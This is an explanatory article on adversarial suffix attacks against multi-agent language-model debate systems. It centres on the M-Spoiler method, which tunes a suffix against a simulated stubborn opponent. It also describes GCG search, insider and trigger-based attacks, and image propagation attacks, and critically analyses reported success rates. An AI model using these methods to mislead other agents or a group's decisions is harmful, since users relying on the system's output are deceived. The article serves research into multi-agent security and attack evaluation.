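# Adversarial inputs against multi-agent language model systems whose structure is hidden from the attacker

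## Debating language models and the attacker who sees only one of them

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers over multiple rounds, and settle on one answer by agreement or vote. Each agent is a language model, a program that continues text, together with instructions that give it a role. Interest in debate grew from 2023, when early tests suggested that it improves the answers of existing models without retraining.

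Debate also complicates attacks that use an adversarial suffix, a short string of tokens that changes a model's output when added to the input. Automatic methods can find such a suffix, but they need a model that the attacker can run and inspect. A debating system may combine agents from several organisations, and the attacker may have that access to only one of them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* whether access to one agent is enough to mislead the whole group. Their method, M-Spoiler, tunes the suffix against a simulated debate.

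### How a debate reaches an answer

The usual debate protocol comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers alone. The program that runs the debate then copies the other agents' answers into each agent's input and asks for an updated answer. It repeats this step for a set number of rounds. Nothing guarantees that the agents will converge, though they almost always did in the paper's experiments.

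Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of ChatGPT for two rounds. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, three agents that voted without seeing each other's answers 69.0%, and three that debated 81.8%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from agents reading each other's answers and revising their own. On school mathematics, the corresponding figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, each plus or minus about four points, so the evidence that debate beats voting is much weaker there. Some debates ended on the right answer even though every agent had started with a wrong one.

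*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the security of debating systems, splits the procedure into three stages: propose, debate and decide. An agent's answer in any debate round depends on the question, its own instructions and all the other agents' answers from the previous round. In the last stage, some systems require the agents to agree, some take a majority vote, and others use a further model to read the final answers and write the output.

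A sentence from a film review illustrates the stages. It comes from SST-2, a collection of review sentences that people have labelled positive or negative, which Liu and colleagues used as one of their test tasks. The sentence reads "it's a scattershot affair, but when it hits its mark it's brilliant", and its label is positive. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, judge it. A and B answer Positive and point to "brilliant", while C answers Negative and points to "scattershot". The program then gives each agent the other two agents' answers and reasons, so C sees two Positive answers, while A and B each see one Positive and one Negative. In the next round A and B repeat their answers, and C changes to Positive because the end of the sentence outweighs its beginning. The system outputs Positive. If C had stayed with Negative, a majority vote would still have produced Positive, but a system that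 requires all agents to agree would have had no answer.

Suppose that the attacker in this example wants Negative and knows only the model that C runs on. C is then the target agent, and A and B are partner agents. C first answered Negative, but the group still finished on Positive. Du and colleagues found their agents relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of training on instructions and human feedback. When they prompted the agents to trust their own solutions more, debates ran longer and ended in better answers. A suffix that only secures C's opening answer may therefore achieve very little. The attacker needs C to keep answering Negative after reading two objections, and to give reasons that persuade at least one of the other agents.

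### Turning a wanted answer into a number

To search for a suffix by computer, the attacker needs a score that says how close the model is to giving the wanted output. Language models supply one almost for free. They work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any sequence of tokens the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer output is the product of these values, each taken with the earlier tokens already in place:

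$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the input of $n$ tokens and $H$ is the length of the output. If the first token of a two-token output has probability 0.5 and the second, given the first, has 0.4, the whole output has probability 0.2.

The adversarial loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the output that the attacker wants:

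$$\mathcal{L}(x^{s}\oplus x^{adv})=-\log p(x^{t}\mid x^{s}\oplus x^{adv})$$

In this formula, $x^{s}$ is the original input (the film review with its question), $x^{adv}$ is the suffix, $x^{t}$ is the output the attacker wants, and $\oplus$ joins two strings end to end. A low loss means the model is likely to produce that output. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "Negative" a probability of 0.02. The loss, using natural logarithms, is then about 3.9. A suffix that raises the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69, and one that raises it to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11. The attacker tries to find the tokens of $x^{adv}$ that minimize the loss.

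In a task with fixed labels, the attacker wants the model to output the wrong label. The target is harder to define for open-ended requests, because many different replies would serve the attacker equally well. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by scoring only the opening words of a compliant reply, reasoning that a model that begins this way will probably continue.

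### Greedy coordinate gradient search and its successors

The same paper introduced greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Liu and colleagues later used as their baseline. GCG addresses the difficulty of optimizing discrete tokens. An attacker can gradually reduce the loss by making tiny changes to an image's pixels, but can't make a tiny change to a token. Trying every replacement would take too much computation, because a single step with a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 would require 640,000 runs of the model.

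GCG uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the input changes, to choose which token replacements to try. It represents each position in the suffix as a list of zeros with a single one marking the current token. One backward pass through the model then estimates how swapping in each vocabulary token at each position would change the loss. The estimate assumes the loss is linear near the current suffix, so it can be badly wrong for any particular swap. GCG therefore keeps the most promising candidates at each position, draws a random batch from them, runs the model on each to get its exact loss, and adopts the swap with the lowest loss. It then repeats the process with the new suffix.

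An older method, AutoPrompt, worked in much the same way but chose one position in advance at each step and tried swaps only there. GCG searches over all positions, which made a surprisingly large difference. Zou and colleagues report that when they tried to make Vicuna, an open model, output an exact string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%.

Plain GCG is now a historical reference point. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, combined several good token swaps in one step and started searches on harder inputs from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. They report success rates near 100% on four models. Other work changes different parts of the procedure. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) cites a model trained to generate suffixes from successful examples and a study of where in the input to insert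 the tokens. Its own method runs several short searches and selects which ones to continue. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a predicted gradient and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent designs, runs and revises new search algorithms, starting from a collection of existing ones.

Results obtained with plain GCG thus probably understate how well a current attacker could tune a suffix on a model they can run. It is less clear whether they also understate the effect on the partner agents, because that depends on transfer, the degree to which a suffix tuned in one setting works in another. Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on several open models at once and reached up to 84% success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025)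 still describes transfer across models and model families as weak in the GCG variants of its time. A better search lowers the loss on the model the suffix is tuned on, but the partner agents usually run on other models.

### Why one known agent is not enough for the obvious attack

If the attacker could run every agent, the natural extension would be to add up their losses. With $M$ agents, and $\mathcal{L}_j$ as the loss on agent $j$, the search becomes

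$$\min_{x^{adv}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}_j(x^{s}\oplus x^{adv})$$

For the film review, this means computing the probability that each of A, B and C will answer Negative, for every candidate suffix. An attacker who knows only C can compute only C's probability. Seeing the answers of A and B would not supply the other two, because the attacker cannot tell from an answer of Positive whether Negative had a probability of 0.4 or 0.0001. The answers also provide no gradient for choosing which token to change. The attacker therefore cannot calculate the sum that the search is supposed to minimise.

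Even when the attacker has all the models, the sum is an incomplete guide, because each term scores an agent's reply to the altered question and leaves out the messages that the agents later read. A suffix could do well on every term and still fail once the agents begin to object to one another. Models also often use different tokenizers, the components that divide text into tokens, so a swap in one model's vocabulary may have no counterpart in another's. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* therefore states the combined objective for models that share a tokenizer.

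Liu and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, borrowing their terms from game theory:

- Full information means that the attacker knows all the agents. To attack a pair made of Qwen2 and Vicuna, they did not minimise the sum above but placed both real models in the simulated debate.
- Incomplete information means that the attacker knows one agent. They tuned suffixes on Qwen2 and tested them on pairs that contained Qwen2 and a different model, such as Llama 3.
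- Zero information means that the attacker knows none. They again tuned on Qwen2, but tested on pairs without it, such as Llama 3 with Vicuna.

All of these are small open models from 2023 and 2024. As expected, attacks were more successful when the attacker had more information.

An attacker with incomplete information has two options. They can leave the unknown agents out of the objective and tune the suffix only on the target agent's first answer, which gives the one-turn baseline. Or they can use a stand-in for the unknown agents, as M-Spoiler does with a second copy of the target agent.

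### What the attacker does not know

An attacker who knows one agent may not know the other agents' models, their instructions, their number, the conversation itself, or the topology (which agents receive messages from which others). The experiments differ a good deal in which of these they hide, and their success rates can't be compared without that information.

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies an insider, a malicious agent that takes part in the debate and writes its own messages. *WebWeaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the attacker control of one agent, but there the attacker aims to reconstruct the topology.

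| | Liu and colleagues (M-Spoiler) | Ju and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' models | Hidden | Weights and internal states hidden | Weights hidden |
| Partners' instructions | Same task instructions in the simulation and in the test | Known by default; withheld or reworded in separate tests | Not used directly; the attacker learns each agent's style from labelled dialogues |
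| Number of agents | Not used in tuning | Known | Known, along with who takes part |
| Topology | Not used in tuning | Known | Hidden; the attacker tries to recover it |
| Conversation | Hidden; the suffix is fixed beforehand | The insider reads its neighbours' messages and holds past transcripts | The attacker reads what reaches its own agent and can ask neighbours for more |

Liu and colleagues' attacker sees the least, but slightly more than the phrase "only one agent" suggests. The system prompts stayed the same during tuning and testing, so the simulated debate used the same task instructions as the real one. An outsider attacking a deployed system would have to guess those instructions. Ju and colleagues' insider knows much more about the system but cannot run the other agents' models.

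Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied a different kind of system, in which one agent splits a request into parts and sends them to specialised agents. Their attacker places a trigger phrase in the request and a tampered template in one of those agents, while the models and the routing logic remain black boxes. The paper rules out any change to the routing mechanism but includes a "routing bias" among the quantities the attacker optimises. This inconsistency matters when interpreting its success rates.

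What an attacker can change matters as much as what they know. M-Spoiler's attacker can only add text to the question, whereas an insider can answer objections as they arise. *MADBench* sorts its attacks by whether the attacker controls the component that runs the debate, some of the agents, or the documents and tools the agents consult.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attack succeeds. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the specific output the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any incorrect answer, such as any of the three wrong options on a four-option multiple-choice question.

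Liu and colleagues applied different rules to small and large systems. With two agents, a targeted attack succeeds only if both agree on the attacker's output, so the partner can block it alone. With more than two, a majority is enough. If the target agent already gives the wanted answer, the attack needs half of its partners when the total number of agents is odd and slightly more than half when it is even. That means one of two partners in a system of three, two of three in a system of four, three of five in a system of six, and 50 of 100 in a system of 101. Going from two agents to three therefore lowers the share of partners the attack must persuade from all to half. This does not necessarily make the attack easier, because two partners who agree with each other also give the target agent more reason to back down.

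An untargeted attack, by contrast, is easier against two agents than against three. With two agents, the target agent only has to keep disagreeing, since a deadlock is not the correct answer. In a three-agent vote, the other two agents can outvote it.

This probably explains a large gap in Liu and colleagues' results. They paired Qwen2 with Llama 2 and asked the two models to label requests as harmful or safe. The one-turn baseline succeeded on 25.69% of inputs as a targeted attack and on 68.05% as an untargeted one. The task has only two labels, so a wrong label is always the attacker's label. If the same suffixes went into both counts, most of the extra 42 points must be debates in which the agents never agreed. Whether these should count as manipulating a group's decision depends on how the system handles disagreement. The attack delays the decision if the system passes such cases to a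 person, but may steer it if the system falls back on a default answer.

The voting rule can also exclude the attacker's answer. In the debates that Ju and colleagues ran, only the honest agents' answers count toward the majority, so with three honest agents, the attacker has to persuade two of them to give the wrong answer.

Some wrong answers would have occurred without an attack. *MADBench* excludes them by counting only tasks that the system gets right when it isn't attacked. Liu and colleagues instead report the rate without a suffix alongside the others. For their Qwen2 pairs, it is between 0 and 2.5%, too low to explain much of the measured success. They had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, read each debate and decide whether the agents had agreed and on what, and then spot-checked its conclusions.

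## Tuning a suffix against a simulated stubborn opponent

A suffix from the one-turn baseline often fails in a debate because the target agent drops the attacker's answer once it reads an objection. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two debates about the same input. With a baseline suffix, the target struggled to defend the attacker's answer and was easily swayed by its partner. With an M-Spoiler suffix, the target argued for that answer each time, and the two agents ended on the wrong label.

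The difference comes from what each search measures. The baseline minimises only the adversarial loss on the target's first answer, written $\mathcal{L}_0$ from here on. By the second answer, the target's input also contains its first answer, $a_0$, and the objection that followed, $o_0$. The loss on the second answer is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_1=-\log p(x^{t}\mid x^{s}\oplus x^{adv}\oplus a_0\oplus o_0)$$

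The baseline can make $\mathcal{L}_0$ very small but leave $\mathcal{L}_1$ large, because it never tests the suffix followed by an objection. The agents are even more likely to change their minds because Liu and colleagues instruct ordinary agents to treat other agents' opinions as advice and to keep their own conclusion only if they think it is right.

It is harder to explain why a partner gives way to a target that holds firm. Liu and colleagues showed ten people 48 of the misleading replies, drawn from two tasks. The readers agreed with almost none of the replies that called a harmful request safe. Agreement was close to 30% for replies that denied that two equivalent questions meant the same thing. In the first task, the agents therefore gave way to arguments that people found unconvincing. They may have reacted to the target's persistence or to the form of its replies. If the partner's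 copy of the question also carried the suffix, the suffix may have affected the partner directly. The study is too small, and too unlike the debates, to separate these explanations.

### The simulated debate, step by step

M-Spoiler, which Liu and colleagues presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025, brings the objection into the search. It runs three copies of the target's model under different instructions. One plays the target agent as it would behave in the real system. Another, the stubborn agent, defends the correct answer. The critical agent reads several replies from the stubborn agent and picks the firmest. Each step of the search then goes as follows:

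1. The target agent reads the question with the current suffix and answers.
2. The stubborn agent reads that answer and writes several replies.
3. The critical agent picks the reply that defends the correct answer most strongly.
4. The target agent reads this reply and answers again.
5. The program computes a loss and a gradient for each of the target's answers and combines them across the simulated rounds.
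6. The combined gradient yields a shortlist of token swaps. The program puts each resulting suffix through the simulated debate and keeps the one with the lowest combined loss.

In the film review example, the attacker can run C's model and wants the answer Negative. The stubborn agent is a copy of C instructed to stick to Positive. It disagrees if C answers Negative and agrees if C answers Positive, in which case the critical agent picks the reply that agrees most strongly. A suffix that fails on C's first answer tends to do badly on the second as well, because C's input now includes a reply supporting its first answer.

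The attacker has to know the correct answer to write these instructions, which is easy for a film review but less so for a hard problem. In a multiple-choice algebra task, Liu and colleagues told the stubborn agent only which option to reject and left it to work out the right one, so the agent may have defended another wrong option in its objections.

The search stops when the simulated debate settles on the attacker's answer, or after 500 steps. The first condition is hard to meet because the stubborn agent would have to break its instructions, so many searches probably ran for all 500 steps.

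The attacker reruns the debate after computing a gradient because the gradient misses part of the effect of a swap. The gradient estimates how $\mathcal{L}_1$ would change if one token of the suffix changed while $a_0$ and $o_0$ stayed the same. But a new suffix may lead C to give a different reason for its first answer, and the stubborn agent may then object in different words. The gradient doesn't account for these changes because the replies are discrete text, whereas rerunning the exchange captures the whole effect.

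Simulating the opponent also adds computation to every step. The baseline scores a candidate suffix with one run of the model on a fixed piece of text. M-Spoiler has to generate the target's first answer and several objections, then choose among the objections, before it can score the second answer.

### Why a copy of the target can stand in for unknown partners

The attacker generates the simulated objections with a copy of C, the only model it can run. A copy of C is a reasonable substitute for the real partner on narrow tasks. When judging a film review, each agent picks one of two labels and gives a reason of at most 15 words. A partner that defends Positive will probably point to the word "brilliant", whichever model it runs on, and so would a copy of C. A suffix that keeps C on Negative after a simulated objection therefore has a fair chance of keeping it there after a real one.

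The stubborn agent is also meant to be a harder opponent than most real partners because, unlike an ordinary agent, it is instructed not to change its mind. The critical agent makes the test harder still by discarding the weaker objections. If C withstands the firmest of several replies, it should also withstand a typical one.

The full-information test described earlier directly checks the substitution. When Liu and colleagues put the real Llama 2 in the stubborn agent's place, the tuned suffixes succeeded against Llama 2 in 62.2% of cases, compared with 57.6% when a copy of Qwen2 was in that place. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the second figure (5.5 points), so for this pair, at least, the attacker lost little by not knowing the partner.

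The simulated opponent rests on assumptions that the experiments mostly satisfy by design. The real agents have the same task instructions and reply format as the simulated ones. In systems of more than two agents, each agent reads one randomly chosen reply from its peers, so the target still faces a single objection at a time. Under the protocol of Du and colleagues, it would read all the other agents' answers together. Two or three agents that agree with one another could be harder to resist than one stubborn agent, and the simulation does not include that case. Long free-form arguments would also vary more between models than a label with a short reason.

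The objective is also limited because every loss in the simulation measures the target's answers and none measures whether the stubborn agent changes its own. M-Spoiler therefore tunes the suffix to make the target persist in its answer. The target may then persuade a real partner, but the search does not optimize for that.

### Combining the rounds into one score

The program needs a single number to compare suffixes. With $N$ simulated rounds, counted from zero, M-Spoiler uses a weighted average of the target's losses:

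$$\omega_{\mathcal{L}}=\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\alpha^{k}\,\mathcal{L}_k}{\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\alpha^{k}}$$

The weight of round $k$ before normalisation is $\alpha^k$. If $\alpha$ is 1, all rounds count equally, and smaller values give earlier rounds a larger share of the weight. Liu and colleagues chose 0.6 after trying four values. With two rounds, the raw weights are 1 and 0.6, which become 0.625 and 0.375 when divided by their sum. With three rounds, the normalised weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18.

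Liu and colleagues argue for favouring early rounds, on the intuition that a target which first gives the correct answer is very unlikely to switch to the wrong one later. A suffix that fails at the start would therefore be unlikely to succeed in later rounds.

They define the combined gradient in the same weighted form, but by default they average the gradients equally and apply the weights only to the losses. Both rounds therefore count equally when the program shortlists swaps, but the first answer counts for more when the program chooses among them.

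An invented example shows how the choice can change. Suppose that the search has two candidate suffixes for the film review:

| Candidate | Loss on C's first answer | Loss after the objection | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.850 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.775 |

Candidate A's losses correspond to a 67% chance that C's first answer is Negative and a 20% chance that its answer is Negative after the objection. For candidate B, the probability falls only from 50% to 41%. The one-turn baseline uses only the first loss, so it keeps A. M-Spoiler computes $0.625\times0.4+0.375\times1.6=0.85$ for A and $0.625\times0.7+0.375\times0.9=0.775$ for B, so it keeps B.

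If $\alpha$ were below about 0.43, the first answer would carry so much weight that A would win again. The score is an average at any $\alpha$, so a suffix can make up for a weak second answer with a very strong first one. A suffix can therefore score well even if the target does not hold its position in every round.

### An earlier attack tuned on agents' conversations

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used exchanges between agents for tuning before M-Spoiler did. It tuned an image to attack agents that accept both pictures and text. The agents chatted in random pairs. One agent retrieved an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image. The attackers wanted agents to retrieve the altered image repeatedly, and both agents in a pair to output a chosen sentence. To collect conversations for tuning, they ran their own attack-free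 system of 64 agents for 32 rounds. The 32 chats in each round gave them 1,024 records, and they used 512 for tuning and the rest for validation. They then released the image into a new system of 256 agents with unfamiliar personas, and nearly every agent had produced the sentence by round 24. All the agents ran on the same model and image retriever, both known to the attackers, who therefore had much more information than the attacker in M-Spoiler.

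The records also stayed fixed while the image changed, whereas M-Spoiler generates a new exchange with an opponent for every candidate suffix. The fixed records may have made the attack by Gu and colleagues less reliable. When they allowed only very slight changes to the image, some images kept spreading but stopped producing the sentence. They suggest that the agents' conversations had drifted from those used in tuning.

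### The experiments and the main result

Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 as the target in most tests because it beat other models of its size on most of their datasets. They usually paired it with Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral, Guanaco or a second copy of Qwen2, all similarly small and dated.

In the default task, the agents label requests as harmful or safe, and the attacker wants the group to call a harmful request safe. Six other tasks cover the sentiment of film reviews, grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions are equivalent, algebra and school mathematics. The small models could not reliably solve the school mathematics problems, so Liu and colleagues tried to force one fixed wrong number there rather than overturn a correct decision.

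The suffixes were tuned on 48 requests, with three random seeds. Each suffix started as 20 copies of one punctuation mark. M-Spoiler used two simulated rounds. The model that judged the finished debates was instructed to count an agent's refusal to assess a request as a verdict of "harmful", so refusals counted against the attack.

The reported averages are consistent with 48 inputs scored three times each, since 72.91% corresponds to 105 successes out of 144, and 96.52% to 139. The objective is also written for a single input, so the main tests appear to use the same requests for tuning and scoring. If so, they measure whether a suffix works on a new group of agents considering the same question, but not whether it works on new questions.

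In the main result, with Llama 3 as the partner, the success rate was 72.9% for the baseline and 96.5% for M-Spoiler. The standard deviations across seeds were 5.9 and 1.0 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The tests against Llama 2, where many baseline debates probably ended in deadlock, show the source of the improvement more clearly. The pair settled on the correct answer in about 32% of debates with baseline suffixes and about 5% with M-Spoiler suffixes, so the target rarely gave way under M-Spoiler. The targeted rate rose from 25.7% to 57.6%, but more than a third of the M-Spoiler debates probably still ended in disagreement. This fits M-Spoiler's objective, which rewards persistence but has no term for persuasion.

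Other partners were much less affected, and with Vicuna the targeted rate rose by only one point.

The comparison also doesn't control for computation. The limit of 500 applies to search steps, and an M-Spoiler step takes many more runs of the model than a baseline step, so a baseline with the same computing budget could search for longer. That might help somewhat, but the baseline suffixes already worked well on Qwen2, succeeding 95.8% of the time when the partner was another copy of it. Further search on the first answer would still not test them against an objection.

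### Does the gain survive a different search method?

M-Spoiler defines what the search should minimise, so in principle it works with any search method. Liu and colleagues tried four. The first three were plain GCG and two variants of Jia and colleagues' improved GCG, one of which starts from a suffix that worked on an easier input. The fourth, AutoDAN, starts from hand-written text and refines it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidates and keeps the best. Its suffixes read like ordinary language, which helps them pass filters that catch GCG suffixes.

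The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, of the one-turn baseline and then M-Spoiler. Qwen2 is the target throughout.

| Search method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2 | Mistral | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 25.7 → 57.6 | 72.9 → 96.5 | 6.6 → 7.6 | 95.8 → 98.6 | 15.3 → 20.1 | 6.9 → 15.3 |
| Jia and colleagues, ordinary start | 31.3 → 56.4 | 68.8 → 89.7 | 10.4 → 11.3 | 91.7 → 97.4 | 12.5 → 17.9 | 2.1 → 7.1 |
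| Jia and colleagues, full method | 25.3 → 43.4 | 75.3 → 83.0 | 6.3 → 12.8 | 95.8 → 96.7 | 16.7 → 27.7 | 6.3 → 8.5 |
| AutoDAN | 52.3 → 55.8 | 91.7 → 93.8 | 8.3 → 4.1 | 100 → 100 | 9.4 → 5.7 | 14.6 → 35.4 |

M-Spoiler did better in all 18 comparisons that used GCG or its improved versions, so its advantage is not specific to plain GCG. Some of the gains are tiny, but those against Llama 2 are at least 18 points each.

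Liu and colleagues also write that their framework consistently outperforms every baseline, but the AutoDAN results contradict this. The success rate fell from 8.3% to 4.1% with Vicuna and from 9.4% to 5.7% with Mistral, and it stayed at 100% with Qwen2. The gains with Llama 2 and Llama 3 were within the spread of the runs. The only large gain was with Guanaco, at almost 21 points. The average change across the other five partners was slightly negative.

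One possible reason is that a genetic algorithm needs only a score for each candidate. If Liu and colleagues kept that part of AutoDAN unchanged, the gradients from the later round were not used to propose new text, and M-Spoiler could affect only which candidates survived. Another possible reason is that AutoDAN's one-turn suffixes already did well where M-Spoiler helps GCG most. They reached 52.3% against Llama 2, about twice the GCG baseline and close to the 57.6% of GCG with M-Spoiler. Against Llama 3 they reached 91.7%. For these two partners, switching from GCG to AutoDAN helped nearly as much as adding the simulated debate to GCG, and combining AutoDAN with the debate added little more.

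The improved GCG results do not clearly show that plain GCG understates the threat to a group. With the full version of Jia and colleagues' method, the one-turn baseline scored 25.3% against Llama 2 in these debates, almost the same as with plain GCG. Combined with M-Spoiler, the method did worse than plain GCG against Llama 2 and Llama 3, and better against Vicuna and Mistral. A search that performs better on a model the attacker can run does not reliably produce a suffix that performs better in a group.

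### Does a longer suffix do the same job?

Liu and colleagues compared starting suffix lengths of 10, 20 and 30 punctuation marks, and M-Spoiler had the higher average in all 18 combinations of length and partner. A longer suffix gives the search more tokens to change, so it might have made up for the missing objection without simulated debate.

The advantage varied by partner model. With Llama 2, it was between 24 and 32 points at every length. With Vicuna, it was at most 2.3 points, and the spreads of the two methods overlapped at every length. The spreads also overlapped with a second copy of Qwen2, where the baseline already succeeded in more than 95% of cases, leaving little room for improvement. The evidence of a gain with these two partners is weak at any length.

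Longer suffixes usually helped the baseline, but not enough to make up for its lack of a simulated objection. Against Llama 3, the baseline succeeded in 73.2% of cases with 10 marks and 81.3% with 30, while M-Spoiler reached 93.5% with only 10. Against Llama 2, M-Spoiler succeeded in 48.5% of cases with 10 marks, and the baseline in 27.1% with 30. Length mattered most against Mistral, where the baseline rose from 8.3% to 20.8%, almost matching the 21.7% that M-Spoiler achieved at the shortest length.

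## What adding simulated rounds does to attack success

The standard M-Spoiler search exposes the target agent to a single objection. A real partner may object more than once, and Liu and colleagues tested an extension that adds a second objection and a third answer. They also removed the critical agent from the two-round version to see how much it contributes.

### Four versions of the search

All four versions tune the suffix on Qwen2. The version without a critical agent passes the stubborn agent's objection directly to the target. The table shows targeted attack success rates in per cent, and its last column is the unweighted average over the six partners.

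| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn baseline | 25.7 | 72.9 | 6.6 | 95.8 | 15.3 | 6.9 | 37.2 |
| Two rounds, no critical agent | 52.1 | 93.8 | 13.9 | 98.6 | 20.9 | 11.8 | 48.5 |
| Two rounds, critical agent | 57.6 | 96.5 | 7.6 | 98.6 | 20.1 | 15.3 | 49.3 |
| Three rounds, critical agent | 63.9 | 96.5 | 17.7 | 99.3 | 47.9 | 9.7 | 55.8 |

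Liu and colleagues conclude that the simulated debate, the critical agent and the third round all improve the attack. On average, the first simulated objection adds 11.3 points, the critical agent only 0.8 and the third round 6.5.

The first objection is also the only addition that raised attack success against every partner. About 70% of its total gain came from Llama 2 and Llama 3. After that, the third round could add little, at least against Llama 3, where the attack already succeeded 96.5% of the time. The second copy of Qwen2 also left little room for improvement.

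### One partner accounts for most of the third round's gain

About 70% of the gain from the third round comes from Mistral, where the success rate rose from 20.1% to 47.9%. If each rate covers 144 debates, which would fit most of the figures, successes rose from 29 to 69. Across the other five partners, the average rate rose by only 2.3 points. The rate rose by ten points against Vicuna and six against Llama 2, but against Guanaco it fell from 15.3% to 9.7%, or from 22 successes to 14.

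The search cannot have favoured Mistral over Guanaco, because it used neither model. The three-round suffixes must have become better against Mistral and worse against Guanaco because of how those models reacted to Qwen2's replies, or to the suffix itself if they saw it. The six columns are not independent tests, because every partner faced the same suffixes. An unusually good batch could raise the success rates in several columns at once.

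Deadlocks may explain the Mistral result. With two simulated rounds, half of the debates with Mistral ended on something other than the correct answer, but only 20.1% ended on the attacker's answer. In the other 30% or so, the agents presumably never agreed. If the target kept its answer for longer, many of those deadlocks might become successful attacks, which alone could produce a rate of 47.9%. However, deadlocks were even more common with Llama 2, at around 37%, and the third round raised the success rate there by only six points. So persistence can't be the whole explanation, unless Mistral agents yield to a persistent opponent much more readily than Llama 2 agents do. Liu and colleagues do not give untargeted rates for the three-round version, which would show whether the number of deadlocks fell.

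### What the critical agent adds

The critical agent raised the success rate against Llama 2, Llama 3 and Guanaco by three to six percentage points. It made no difference with a second Qwen2 and almost none with Mistral. Against Vicuna, it lowered the rate from 13.9% to 7.6%.

The critical agent is meant to make the test harder, but picking the firmest reply each time probably also makes the objections more alike. A suffix could then become good at resisting one style of objection but do worse against a partner that argues differently. Nobody has tested this explanation for the Vicuna result.

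Liu and colleagues also did not test three rounds without the critical agent. Vicuna's rate of 17.7% in the three-round version is higher than either of its two-round rates, so a third round may offset any reduction in attack success caused by the critical agent, or may work even better without it. Testing three rounds without the critical agent would also be useful in practice, because the agent requires several objections where one would otherwise be enough.

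### Why a further round can both help and hinder

The third round adds a loss on the target's third answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_2=-\log p(x^{t}\mid x^{s}\oplus x^{adv}\oplus a_0\oplus o_0\oplus a_1\oplus o_1)$$

Here $a_1$ is the target's second answer and $o_1$ is the objection to it. In the film review example, C calls the review Negative, reads an objection that points to "brilliant", repeats Negative and then reads another objection. A two-round search stops before that last step, so it can't distinguish a suffix that makes C keep its answer once from one that makes C keep it repeatedly. A three-round search can, although the third answer gets only about 18% of the weight when the program chooses among candidates.

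Adding simulated rounds makes the suffix harder to optimize. A suffix that starts as 20 punctuation marks now has to produce the attacker's answer in three contexts, and a token swap that helps in one may hurt in another. Liu and colleagues found that the loss fell more slowly during the search with each added round. They take this as a sign that the search space has become more complex and that good suffixes take longer to find.

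The loss curves are hard to compare because the three versions minimise different quantities. The baseline's loss covers only an answer given before any objection, while the others also average in answers given after one or two objections. If those later answers are harder to control, the average loss will stay higher even when the search works equally well.

Chance probably plays a part as well. The stubborn agent can word its objection differently each time, so a candidate suffix may score well because the objection happened to be weak. Two objections in the exchange create more opportunities for this, and the program may adopt swaps that don't help.

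Each step also takes longer. Suppose the stubborn agent writes three replies per objection. For every candidate, a two-round search must generate five pieces of text (the target's first answer, the three replies and the critical agent's choice) before it can score the second answer. A three-round search must generate ten before it can score the third. The third round therefore roughly doubles the text the models generate per candidate, and the inputs get longer too.

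The three-round loss falls more slowly, so its search was probably further from finished at the 500-step limit, and a higher limit might have raised its success rate. But the three-round search also used far more computation to complete those 500 steps. With the same computation, an attacker could run about twice as many two-round steps, or run several two-round searches from different starting points and keep the best suffix. Liu and colleagues report success rates only for the finished suffixes, not against computing time, so the published results can't show which approach would work better.

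### Does it help to favour the early rounds?

M-Spoiler's loss gives more weight to early answers, on the argument that the target's opening position anchors the rest of the debate. Liu and colleagues reported results at four values of $\alpha$ for both the baseline and M-Spoiler. The weights in the table are for two simulated rounds, and the success rates are in per cent.

| $\alpha$ | Weight on first answer | Baseline, Llama 2 | M-Spoiler, Llama 2 | Baseline, six-partner average | M-Spoiler, six-partner average |
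|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 21.5 | 49.3 | 35.6 | 45.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 29.9 | 50.0 | 37.7 | 46.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 25.7 | 57.6 | 37.2 | 49.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 29.9 | 55.6 | 36.7 | 48.0 |

They write that 0.6 "consistently yields the best results" for both methods. For M-Spoiler, it was the best value against Llama 2, Llama 3 and Guanaco, tied with 1.0 against Vicuna and Mistral, and was the worst of the four against a second Qwen2, though by less than a point. For the baseline, 0.6 gave the lowest rate against Llama 3, and at least one other value did better against Llama 2 and Vicuna.

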